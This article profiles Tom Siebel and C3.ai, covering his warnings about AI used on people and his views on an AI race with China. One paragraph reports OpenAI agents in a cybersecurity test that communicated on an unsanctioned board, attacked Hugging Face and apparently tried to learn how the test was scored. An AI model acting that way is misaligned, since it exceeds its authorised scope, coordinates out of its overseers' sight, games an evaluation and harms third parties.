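# Tom Siebel's warnings about dangerous uses of AI and the race with China

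## Who is Tom Siebel, and what does his company sell?

Tom Siebel (born 1952) is an American software entrepreneur. He founded Siebel Systems, which sold sales software to large companies in the 1990s. He also founded C3.ai and is its chief executive. C3.ai sells artificial intelligence (AI) to companies, government agencies and armed forces. Since about 2018, he has warned in interviews, talks and a book that AI will help those who have it to manipulate, sort and watch people, and that the United States must not lose an AI contest with China. He wants laws against harmful uses of AI and data but opposes agencies that would inspect algorithms.

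Siebel has something to sell, partly to the governments he is advising. That doesn't prove those opinions wrong, but it makes his business a sensible place to start.

### From sales software to C3.ai

Siebel earned a bachelor's in history, an MBA and a master's in computer science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. From 1984 to 1990 he was an executive at the database company Oracle. In 1989 he proposed that Oracle turn an internal tool for its sales force into a commercial product, but Larry Ellison, who ran the company, did not think it would make money. Siebel founded Siebel Systems in 1993 to sell similar software, now called customer relationship management software, which tracks a company's dealings with its customers. By his own account, the firm had more than 8,000 employees and over $2 billion in annual revenue by 2000. Oracle bought it for about $5.8 billion in a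 deal that closed in January 2006.

He started his next company, C3, in January 2009. The C stood for carbon and the 3 for "measure, mitigate and monetize", since the plan was to help companies manage their carbon footprints. C3.ai describes its later history in its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). It released an energy management product in 2010. After a study by the consultants McKinsey, it turned to electric utilities and became C3 Energy. In 2016 it became C3 IoT, after the "internet of things", the network of sensors that report from machines and buildings. It changed its name again in 2019 because many customers thought it manufactured sensors.

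C3.ai's product has changed less than its name. For most of its history, the company has sold predictive AI, models that learn from past data to forecast events such as the failure of an aircraft part or an oil pump. Its early sales were small, with revenue of $63.9 million from 2013 to 2015 and $120.4 million from 2016 to 2018, compared with $1.9 billion from 2019 to 2026.

C3.ai listed its shares in New York on 9 December 2020, under the ticker symbol "AI", at $42 each. They closed that day at $92.49 and reached a record close of $177.47 two weeks later.

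In early 2025 doctors diagnosed Siebel with giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that badly damaged his sight. C3 AI began looking for a successor in July. Stephen Ehikian, a former acting head of the US government's procurement agency, took over as chief executive on 1 September 2025, and Siebel stayed on as executive chairman. Siebel resumed the job of chief executive on 8 May 2026, with Ehikian as president, and C3 AI (2026) put his return in the headline of its June results. In April 2025, before he stepped down, Siebel and entities related to him held about 52% of the votes through a class of shares with 50 votes each.

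Siebel returned to a smaller company. Revenue for the fiscal year to April 2026 was $250.3 million, as reported in Market Inference's *C3.ai surpasses revenue expectations, lowers operating losses* (2026), down from $389.1 million the year before. The net loss grew from $288.7 million to $470.4 million, and the staff fell from 1,181 to 764. C3.ai blamed a disruptive reorganisation of its sales force, "unsatisfactory execution" by that sales force, and Siebel's illness.

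### One product

On 2 December 2026, Siebel told investors that C3.ai had completed "the most important change to our business model since I founded this company" (24/7 Wall St., *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product*, 2026). From now on, he said, C3 Code "is the product".

C3 Code builds business applications from a description in ordinary language. A manager might ask for a tool that tracks inventory worldwide and flags the most critical shortages. Several AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) then divide up the work. One sets out the data, another the forecasting model, a third the screens that users will see, and a fourth the security settings. C3.ai promises an application within hours, ready for technical review. As recently as June, the company listed C3 Code as one of five product areas. C3 Code still draws on the older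 products, since it runs on the company's existing platform and starts from ready-made packages for manufacturing, energy and defence. But the company has changed what its sales staff show customers, and its price, which now starts at $1,000 a month for unlimited users.

According to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026), quarterly revenue fell to $53.2 million from $75.1 million a year earlier, and the company withdrew its full-year forecast because the switch made sales harder to predict. The shares fell 34.5% the next day, to $7.19, about 96% below their 2020 peak. Siebel said C3 Code was already earning money but gave no figure, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO confirms C3 Code is live and generating revenue* (2026) pointed out, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the switch is working.

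### Soldiers and civil servants as customers

The American government has become one of C3 AI's steadier sources of business. The company reported that bookings from federal, defence and aerospace customers rose 134% year over year in the quarter that ended in January 2026. These customers accounted for 55% of all bookings that quarter, according to Zacks' *C3.ai's Federal Momentum Builds*.

I would not read that as "more than half of C3.ai's income comes from the state".

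Bookings are signed contracts, which become revenue over months or years. The category also includes private aerospace firms, and a few large deals can greatly change a single quarter's figures. C3.ai also warns shareholders that government agencies often sign for only a year, can cancel at will and stop buying during a federal shutdown. Still, the 22 agreements that C3 AI (2026) announced for the quarter to July 2026 included deals with the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department), the Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Department of Agriculture. Its customers abroad include the Royal Navy and NATO's communications agency.

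Some of the defence products are closer than others to the uses of AI that Siebel warns about. C3 AI Readiness predicts which parts will fail on more than 15 types of aircraft, which few people would object to. C3 AI Decision Advantage merges intelligence from several sources for commanders. C3 AI Intelligence Analysis lets investigators run searches "on people and relationships" across separate collections of data. Whatever its safeguards, it is a tool for watching people, which is one of the uses of AI that Siebel warns about.

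### The 2019 book

Siebel set out his view of business in *Digital Transformation: Survive and Thrive in an Era of Mass Extinction* (2019). His argument is based on four technologies that matured at about the same time. Elastic cloud computing lets a company rent as much computing power as it needs by the hour. Big data is the ability to store and process everything the company records. The internet of things supplies readings from its equipment, and AI finds patterns in the data and makes predictions. A manufacturer with all four can repair a machine before it breaks rather than after. According to Siebel, a competitor without them will eventually go out of business or be sold.

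This is why Siebel writes of a "mass extinction". Peter High, who interviewed him about the book in 2019, cited its main statistic, that 52% of the companies in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue, had dropped off since 2000. Siebel's examples of failed and failing companies included Kodak, Westinghouse, Toys R Us and Sears.

The statistic is weaker than it sounds. A company can leave the list because it merged or because others grew faster, and neither is extinction. Siebel Systems itself ended in a sale for $5.8 billion, which few of its shareholders would have considered a failure. To show that digital technology was responsible, one would also need to know how quickly companies left the list in earlier decades, and how many of those that left had failed for ordinary reasons such as debt.

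Siebel told High that large, established companies such as Walmart, Boeing and JPMorgan Chase had the advantage over start-ups, because AI depends on data and they have the most of it. But he said they should not try to build the software themselves. General Electric's digital arm had spent almost a decade and $7 billion trying, he said, and companies that tried it "invariably will fail" and then buy from a specialist.

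C3.ai is such a specialist, and it mentions the book in the marketing section of its annual report. So the book is partly a sales argument, but Siebel was right that demand for AI would be enormous. C3.ai cites a forecast of more than $450 billion for the AI software market in 2026, though its own revenue is less than 0.1% of that. His advice against building in-house is weaker now because AI coding tools have made building much cheaper. C3.ai acknowledges that its main competitors, its customers' own IT departments, increasingly use these tools, and C3 Code appears to be its response.

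The interview about the book has little on the social costs of AI. Siebel expected industrial AI to make production cheaper, safer and cleaner. The security threat that worried him was foreign malware in American power grids and banks, which is directly connected to his views on China.

### What worries him about generative AI in companies

The book came out three years before ChatGPT. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, then gave Siebel a new product and new dangers to talk about. Most generative AI systems use a large language model (LLM), a generative model trained on very large amounts of text.

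Siebel described three stages of business software at a C3.ai customer event, according to *C3.ai CEO Tom Siebel outlines how AI will transform companies* (Gordon and Murray, 2024). He said traditional software gave companies hindsight, predictive AI gave them forecasts, and generative AI would let every employee get both by asking a question in plain English. He also acknowledged several distinct problems.

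An LLM produces text one piece at a time, usually by drawing each piece from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers at different times. This variation is much less tolerable in a maintenance instruction than in a birthday poem.

Another problem is hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. The model's training rewards plausible text, and a false but plausible part number looks exactly like a real one. Without a source, the reader can't quickly tell them apart, which is why Siebel also listed the lack of traceability as a problem.

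Company secrets can leak in at least two ways. Employees may paste confidential material into an outside service, or the company may train a model on its own files. The permissions on those files don't restrict the model's answers, so a clerk who can't open the salary folder could still get salary records by asking a model trained on them. Siebel also mentioned a greater risk of cyberattack.

The last item was intellectual property. A model trained on other people's books, articles and code can reproduce copyrighted passages, and the company that publishes them may be sued.

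Explainability is the degree to which people can say why a model gave a particular output, and a model without it is called a black box. C3.ai advertises explainability for its predictive software, which might, for example, show the readings that triggered a warning about a pump. Large language models are much harder to explain, which Siebel also uses as an argument against government inspectors.

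### The remedy, step by step

In 2024, Siebel expected retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to solve the problems on his list soon. RAG fetches relevant documents and then has the model answer from them. Gordon and Murray reported this with some enthusiasm, and disclosed that C3.ai is a partner of their magazine, *Fortune*.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, introduced RAG under that name in 2020, and many firms now sell it. C3.ai calls RAG its "proprietary technique", and may well own its particular version.

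C3.ai's own example is a refinery engineer who wants to know why a pump is behaving erratically. With some invented details filled in, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The engineer logs in and types the question. The software checks her role, which allows her to see maintenance records and keeps her out of payroll.
2. The software searches the records she may see: sensor readings, work orders, the manufacturer's manual and inspection reports.
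3. Suppose it finds that vibration has been rising since Tuesday, that a technician replaced a bearing on Monday, and that the manual requires a check of the shaft's alignment after any such replacement.
4. It sends these passages, together with the question, to a language model. The customer chooses the model, from OpenAI, Google or another supplier, and can switch later without rebuilding the application.
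5. The model writes a short answer: the shaft is probably out of line after Monday's repair. Links lead to the work order, the readings and the page of the manual.
6. The engineer opens the links and decides whether to stop the pump.

This is better than asking a chatbot alone. The files stay outside the model, so the company's access permissions still apply, and the engineer can check in a minute what might have taken hours to gather. Customers can choose among models, so they don't depend on one supplier, but this does little to reduce hallucination.

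C3.ai claims in its annual report that RAG grounds every answer in source documents, "preventing hallucination", and that its system can give "deterministic" responses, meaning the same response every time. The search in step 2 can return the same documents every time, but the model in step 5 may still word its answer differently or weigh the documents differently unless the operator has fixed its settings carefully.

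The search may also turn up the manual for a similar pump, or miss the one inspection report that matters. A more interesting problem is that the model inferred that the shaft is out of line, which none of the three documents states. The links support the facts behind the inference, but not the inference itself. Answers to "why" questions are likely to have this gap. Citations also don't make the model explainable, because they show the engineer where to check but not why the model chose this cause over a worn seal.

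### How often retrieval systems get it wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools had made similar promises, which were put to an early test. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to retrieval-based research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without such retrieval hallucinated 43% of the time, so retrieval reduced hallucinations but came nowhere near preventing them. Co-author Christopher Manning was the first holder of a Stanford professorship funded by Siebel's family foundation.

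The models behind those figures are now long out of date. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which can all search the web. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major factual errors affected 20%.

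Neither test settles how well C3.ai's software performs. A refinery's records are tidier than the open web, and the news changes by the hour, so the pump example should produce fewer errors. The models of late 2026 are also far stronger, which should reduce misreadings, though even a better model cannot cite an inspection report that nobody filed. In describing its business to investors, C3.ai gives figures for its patents, its 60,000 automated software tests and the 130 languages its system can handle, but not for how often the system answers wrongly. A few pages after the phrase about preventing hallucination, it acknowledges among the risks to shareholders that "AI algorithms may be flawed".

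That error rate matters more as the product changes. In the pump example, a person checks the answer before anything happens. C3.ai now also sells agents that carry out whole business processes "with minimal human intervention", so a wrong inference can become a work order before anyone has checked it. In a passage about systems that customers build for themselves, the company warns that security weaknesses become more serious when autonomous agents handle sensitive data with little human oversight.

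## Which uses of AI does Siebel call dangerous, and does he fear superintelligence?

Siebel distinguished safe from dangerous AI most clearly in May 2023 at EmTech Digital, *MIT Technology Review*'s conference, where the magazine's editor, Mat Honan, asked him what an ethical use of AI was. According to Hi-Network's *Q&A* (2023), a reprint of Computerworld's account, Siebel said that AI raises no ethical problem when it deals with pressure, temperature or torque. His example was software that predicts a failure on an offshore oil rig. When AI deals with "sociology", by which he meant people, he said it gets "pretty slippery, pretty fast".

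The line happens to put most of C3.ai's original business on the safe side, but it also reflects a difference between data about machines and data about people. A worn bearing vibrates the same way whoever owns the pump, and engineers soon learn whether the forecast was right. Records about people contain other people's judgements, such as whom a manager promoted or whom the police stopped. People may also want reasons for decisions made about them. A month before EmTech, in SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel sees power and peril in AI's march* (2023), Siebel accepted an unexplainable neural network that tells a MiG from a 737, because engineers can measure how well it works, but he did not accept one that judges people.

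But machine data can also be about people. C3.ai's early customers were electric utilities, and smart meter readings taken every 15 minutes show when a household gets up, goes out and leaves on holiday. In 2018 a US appeals court ruled that a city utility in Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it collected such readings, but that the search was reasonable.

### Two requests he says he refused

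At EmTech, Siebel said that around 2020 the undersecretary of the Army had asked him for an AI system to decide whom to assign to a post and whom to promote among about 1.5 million people, including reservists. Siebel replied that C3.ai could build it in about six months, but that it was a really bad idea. He said the system's answer would always be "white, male, went to West Point" (the Army's officer academy).

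A model has no independent measure of a good officer, so it learns from the careers of officers whom earlier boards promoted. If those boards favoured white men from West Point, the model gives such men high scores. The Army promotes them, and their careers become the next batch of training data. Deleting race and sex from the files only partly helps, because schools, postings and hobbies carry much of the same information. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting model that had learned from ten years of mostly male applications and marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

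Still, the promotion boards already have any bias the model would learn from them. An auditor can measure a model's bias by running it on thousands of files, which is much harder to do with a committee. So the case against the Army's system depends on whether it would have been worse than the boards, and Siebel doesn't claim to have tested that.

In Siebel's 2023 account of the other request, someone in an important office in Washington handed the meeting over to a civilian adviser with a doctorate in behavioural psychology. Her third question was whether the government could use C3.ai's system to identify "extremists" in the US population. Siebel told her she was talking to the wrong people.

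He told both stories again in 2024, in Runtime's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel, on a troubling AI request from DC*. He repeated the West Point line but no longer named the Army, and he added that private companies had asked for similar systems. He left out a motive he had given in 2023, that he didn't want to read about C3.ai on the front page of *The New York Times* or testify to Congress about it. In the second story, he no longer mentioned the adviser, and he described the official as almost as senior as anyone in the government. He had said in 2023 that a competitor would do the work "in a heartbeat", and by 2024 he thought that the next vendor had agreed to do it.

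The details of people's stories often change like this, and the core of both stories stayed the same. But both rest on Siebel's word. He named no official and gave no date for the Washington meeting, so there is little to check. The government's interest is at least believable, because CNN reported in May 2021 that the Department of Homeland Security was considering using outside firms to track extremist talk online.

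Siebel objected that nobody had said what an extremist is ("Maybe a white male Christian?"). A model needs labelled examples, so whoever supplies the labels decides which opinions are suspect. Even an accurate system could also flag mostly harmless people, though Siebel didn't make this objection. Suppose that 26,000 of 260 million American adults, or one in 10,000, are dangerous, and that a system correctly classifies 99% of both dangerous and harmless people. It would flag 25,740 dangerous people and about 2.6 million harmless ones, so about 99% of the people flagged would be harmless.

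### Predicting who will fall ill

Siebel expects health care to be the largest commercial use of AI, and C3.ai has sold products for it. He describes combining a whole population's medical records with its genome sequences, then training a model to predict who will get which disease within five years. Doctors could then treat people at risk of diabetes early instead of later in an emergency room. But he told TechRadar that the government or the insurer would hold the same predictions, and could use them to set insurance rates or decide who gets treated first. At EmTech he was certain that insurers would use them to set rates, and said anyone who thought otherwise should "get over it".

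US law already forbids much of this. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has barred health insurers from refusing individual customers because of a pre-existing condition or charging them more for it. Insurers may vary prices by age, location, family size and tobacco use, but not by current or predicted health. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using genetic data, including family medical history. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where Siebel's warning about rates is strongest. Congress could also repeal either law.

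The forecasts are also less precise than he suggests. Shmatko and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model on the records of about 400,000 British volunteers to predict more than 1,000 diseases. Given one person who would develop a disease and one who would not, the model rated the first at higher risk about 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy may be useful to an insurer with millions of customers, but it is much less informative about any one of them.

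His warning about rationing has held up better. In Fortune India's *For All Its Merits, AI Has a Darker Side* (2023), Siebel said that a system need not refuse anyone surgery, because an endless queue has the same effect. American insurers limit care more directly, by using software when they review a doctor's request or a hospital's bill. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how long an elderly patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. They say the company stopped paying when the predicted time ran out. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care but does not decide coverage.

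A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for such care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 as the company automated more of its reviews, though that doesn't prove the software caused the rise. Since January 2026, Medicare, the federal programme for older Americans, has also paid companies in six states to review certain treatments with AI, although a clinician must make any refusal. The software used in these reviews doesn't require a genome or a five-year forecast.

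### Social media and the power to persuade

Siebel told the EmTech audience that social media may be the most destructive invention in human history. He said companies use phones to regulate the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and so manipulate two to three billion people. Feeds show each user more of the kinds of posts that keep them scrolling. He said the results include addiction, depression and suicide, particularly among young women, and a threat to democracy. He also called these systems the main exchange for the slave trade in the Middle East and Asia. In 2019, BBC News Arabic found people selling domestic workers through Instagram and other apps, but that doesn't show that social media is the main market.

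The evidence suggests that social media harms mental health, as Siebel says, but the average effects are small. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to leave one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Users who left Facebook reported feeling better by 0.06 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram by 0.04. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, which fits Siebel's concern. An average can hide serious harm to a few people, and six weeks without an app can't reverse the effects of using it throughout adolescence. Even so, the "most destructive invention" claim needs far stronger evidence.

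Siebel extended the worry to generative AI, arguing that people believe what they see on their screens more than they admit. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well AI persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to his fear in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

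So Siebel was right about AI's power to persuade, but hidden influence, which sounds more sinister, was by far the weaker kind in that experiment. Still, a one-point shift could decide a close election, and a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up differs from a feed that chooses what people see all day.

### Scores, privacy and the police

Siebel told Fortune India in 2023 that "privacy is over" and that every state wants to control its population. He expected China's "social compliance scoring" to spread around the world, including to the United States. China's national system consists mostly of blacklists and records, many of them about companies. It does not give each citizen a single score, as is commonly believed, though some local pilot schemes have used points. For example, a person who ignores a court-ordered debt may be unable to buy a plane ticket. An American state could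 copy that without any AI if it could connect the records.

The danger comes from connecting separate records. A licence plate reader records that a car passed a junction, and a jail records a visitor's name. Each record reveals little by itself, but software that links both to the same person lets an official work out where she went and whom she knows. Siebel told Runtime that nobody can stop companies and governments from gathering data, and that the law should restrict how they use it.

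He spoke even more strongly about criminal justice. "Do you want to be afraid? Go there," he told Runtime, referring to software that predicts who will become a criminal. Police data record arrests rather than crimes, so a neighbourhood with more patrols gets a higher crime estimate, which may lead police to send even more patrols there. In 2016 ProPublica also found racial disparities in COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, the score had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The vendor answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides had a point. Several researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both senses, so someone has to choose between them even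 if the software improves.

C3.ai itself sells software to the police. Its product page, *C3 Law Enforcement*, advertises a single search across police, jail and licence plate records, with maps, background checks and graphs of people's relationships. The company's home county, San Mateo in California, was an early customer. According to Macias's *City Council Agenda Report* (2024), the sheriff's trial dates from January 2021 and was expanded in September 2023 with money from a state grant against organised retail theft. In C3 AI's *San Mateo County Sheriff's Office Wins IDC Smart Cities Award*, published in April 2023, Siebel said he was proud of the project, a month before he warned about AI and people at EmTech.

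A police captain in South San Francisco told the San Mateo Daily Journal that his department could already share data with its neighbours, but that the new software saved time by putting everything in one place. C3 AI's *California Law Enforcement Agencies Accelerate Investigations with Advanced Analytics* (2025) gives figures for an unnamed county of just over 700,000 residents that closely resembles San Mateo. The software had linked 1.9 million identities there and took in 1,500 new case and dispatch records a day. More than 400 people had been trained to use it. A member of a vehicle theft task force estimated that the software could have done four days of investigation in 30 seconds.

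The identities in a police database can belong to victims, witnesses and people passing through as well as suspects, and software rarely removes every duplicate. But the old four-day search protected privacy in a crude way, because no detective would spend four days looking someone up out of curiosity. When a search takes 30 seconds, only rules prevent detectives from doing that.

San Mateo County set rules for the system in the agreement that Macias put before Brisbane's city council. Searches of the system are allowed only for law enforcement purposes. Officers must treat a result as a lead, which cannot by itself justify an arrest or search, and must check it with the agency that supplied the record before seeking a warrant. The sheriff must also limit access for immigration enforcement as far as state and federal law allow. These limits are sensible, but the agencies that use the system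 also enforce them.

C3.ai may since have lost some of this work. According to San Mateo County's *County of San Mateo Board Meeting Update* (2026), the county's supervisors voted 5–0 in January 2026 for a contract with a rival, Peregrine Technologies. The staff report in Coastside Buzz's *San Mateo County Floats Pilot for Public Safety Software* (2026) puts the cost at up to $3.4 million and lists the sheriff and 16 local police departments among the users. Peregrine's platform combines much the same data as C3.ai's. The staff report doesn't mention C3.ai, so it is unclear whether Peregrine replaces it.

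Siebel sells the connected records that would be needed to predict who will become a criminal, a use of AI he condemns, but none of these documents describes C3.ai's software making such predictions. When Runtime asked whether C3.ai prohibits customers from using its technology for facial recognition or weapons targeting, he didn't say yes or no. He said the company turns down work it finds ethically troubling, and told the story of the personnel system.

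Siebel was also proud of C3 AI's work for a federal agency, which is harder to reconcile with that story. In March 2022 the company announced that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts about two million background investigations a year, had chosen C3 AI's platform to speed up security clearances. The agency planned an AI application that would combine each applicant's data and help analysts reach decisions, and later help with continuous checks on people who already held clearances.

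For many federal employees, losing a clearance means losing the job. A model that learned from old clearance decisions could repeat their biases, just as the Army's personnel system would have repeated those of promotion boards. The federal guidelines cover support for sedition or terrorism, so applying them comes close to searching for extremists. The clearance system differs from the Army's in that applicants agree to the investigation, the criteria are public, and the announcement described a tool that helps analysts rather than one that makes the decisions. The Army could have built its system with similar safeguards, but Siebel told the undersecretary not to build it at all.

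### Why he doesn't fear superintelligence

Siebel warns about people misusing AI, mostly officials, insurers and the owners of social networks. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has worried him much less. In about 2018 he told Hohensee, in *Tom Siebel's Warning to the World*, that AI would not surpass human intelligence, at least in creativity. In 2023 he told Fortune India that he was "not a big believer" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He didn't expect computers to become more intelligent than people any time soon, but he did expect that nobody would be able to tell a computer from a person in conversation. That soon came true. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the model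 as the human 73% of the time.

His remark about creativity now looks wrong, because AI has since produced mathematics that it would be odd to call uncreative. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Siebel's doubts about AGI hold up better, since AI is still uneven. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks it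 gave them that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

Siebel has worried that AI acting without people could make mistakes. In a talk at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, which C3 AI summarised, he said that AI systems must never operate unaided. His example was the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet early warning system reported American missiles that did not exist and a human officer doubted the report.

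In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Siebel usually asks who is using AI against whom, but that question has no good answer here, because the people in charge had set an ordinary test and the agents chose the target without being told to attack it.

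A few months earlier, in early 2026, Condoleezza Rice interviewed Siebel for the Hoover Institution. Rice, a former secretary of state who has served on C3.ai's board, asked for his greatest hopes for AI and whether he saw any warning signs. He talked almost entirely about the hopes. He said everyone with a phone would soon be able to ask, in their own language, how to drill a well or handle a breech birth. The nearest he came to a warning was a passing mention of the "demons" that people associate with more advanced AI.

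The conversation was friendly and mostly about American history and his recovery from blindness, so he may not have changed his mind. But he hoped AI would help the government run Medicare, Medicaid and food benefits more cheaply and with much less fraud. That would mean applying AI to people, which has gone badly wrong before. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

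## What does he say about China and military AI?

Siebel has said for years that the United States and China are already at war over AI, and that the United States could lose. Around 2018 he told CNBC that "this is a war you do not want to lose", and by August 2019 Yahoo Finance had published *'We Are at War with China' Over Cyber Technology, Says Tom Siebel* (2019). In July 2020, in *Valley veteran Tom Siebel aims for a three-peat with AI* (2020), he called it "non-kinetic warfare", meaning war without shooting. That December he repeated that "we're at war with China in artificial intelligence", as Kahn reported in *Tom Siebel, CEO of C3.ai, discusses failure and the future* (2020). He was still warning Runtime about losing an AI war in 2024, the same year as NYSE's hour-long interview *The AI Cold War*.

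He may have softened his view since then. In his early 2026 conversation with Rice for the Hoover Institution, he said AI was changing "the way we conduct war" but didn't mention China, and Rice didn't ask about it.

### The argument

Siebel gave his fullest account of the AI race with China in autumn 2020, in the Modern CTO podcast episode *Tomas Siebel*. He agrees with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he expects the leader to be the United States or China, not Russia. He says China's government can direct money and people from the top, take whatever data it wants, and build weapons that American officers would reject as unethical. In his view, the United States has no plan, and its researchers are scattered across garages and storefronts.

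Siebel wants a president to set a national goal, as John F. Kennedy did with the Moon landing. He also wants technology companies to work with the Pentagon, and on CNBC he praised the leaders of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft for doing so despite protests from their employees.

Siebel told the podcast that the national effort needn't be "top-down, federally driven with federal money". Kennedy's Moon programme was all of those things, and NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4%. A few months later, Siebel urged the incoming Biden administration to commit more resources to military and intelligence AI, which sounds closer to Kennedy's approach.

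### Would the leader rule the world?

Putin made his remark to schoolchildren and added that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly on AI. The remark is evidence of what one leader thought, or wanted people to think, and Siebel offers little other support for the claim.

He also doesn't define winning. Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment asked Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, what it means to beat China in AI, and Siebel's argument needs an answer to that question. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not rule the world and couldn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

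AI might differ from other military technologies if it could improve itself, because a lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up, and the leader might dominate. But that would require AI far more capable than people, which Siebel has said he doesn't expect any time soon. Without such AI, the technology looks more like other military technologies, where a lead is valuable but usually temporary.

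### How far apart are the two countries?

Siebel said in the podcast that China was spending as much as $60 billion on AI research that year, then raised the figure to $70 billion. The second number may come from an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, who predicted in 2018 that China's spending on AI would reach $70 billion by 2020. In 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University examined Chinese public spending and estimated that the government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They thought tens of billions unlikely.

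In private AI investment, however, the United States is far ahead of China. Stanford's AI Index put the 2024 totals at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

The gap between the models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable American model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which may matter more to a military. American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is probably wider.

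America has a large lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's biggest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but makes far fewer advanced chips.

Chinese developers may partly make up for this by learning from American models. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

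Siebel was right to take China seriously and to expect the contest to come down to two countries. His description of Chinese AI as "in lockstep" with a state plan is less accurate. Kimi comes from a start-up, Moonshot AI, and its rival DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Siebel also predicted in 2020 that China's system would collapse as the Soviet Union's did, partly because he believed it had no economic growth. By official figures, China's economy has grown by about 5% in most years since.

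China's advantage in data is also less clear than it sounds. Reading everyone's messages helps a government monitor its citizens, but it doesn't help find a submarine or predict when a radar will fail. Those tasks require records from submarines and radars, and the American armed forces have decades of them.

### The Chinese delegations and the Pentagon's call

Chinese officials tried to hire Siebel before the Pentagon did. According to Defense News, which interviewed him in February 2019, delegations of mayors and senior leaders visited every year from 2011 to 2014 to seek his company's help with a $250 billion programme to modernise China's electricity grid. Rice told him to "run, don't walk". He says he told the visitors that his business was developing intellectual property and theirs was stealing it, so he couldn't see how a deal would work.

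In 2020 he gave a second reason, that China would use the technology unethically, and called it the more important one. He may have thought so all along, though he mentioned only theft in the earlier account. He turned down a very large market before he had any military business to protect, which is some evidence that he means what he says about China.

The Pentagon contacted Siebel in 2015, soon after it opened a Silicon Valley office (now called the Defense Innovation Unit) to buy from technology companies. C3.ai had a contract 90 days later.

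### Keeping aircraft in the air

The first project was for the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane that directs other aircraft. The Air Force had about 40 of them. C3.ai had only text to learn from, such as maintenance logs, pilots' notes and oil inspection records, with no stream of sensor readings. Its software extracted useful phrases from the text, such as "high temperature", which could be a warning even though "temperature" alone meant little. It then looked for phrases that tended to accompany failures and used them to predict future failures. The system was live within six months and cost, by Siebel's account, "a couple million bucks".

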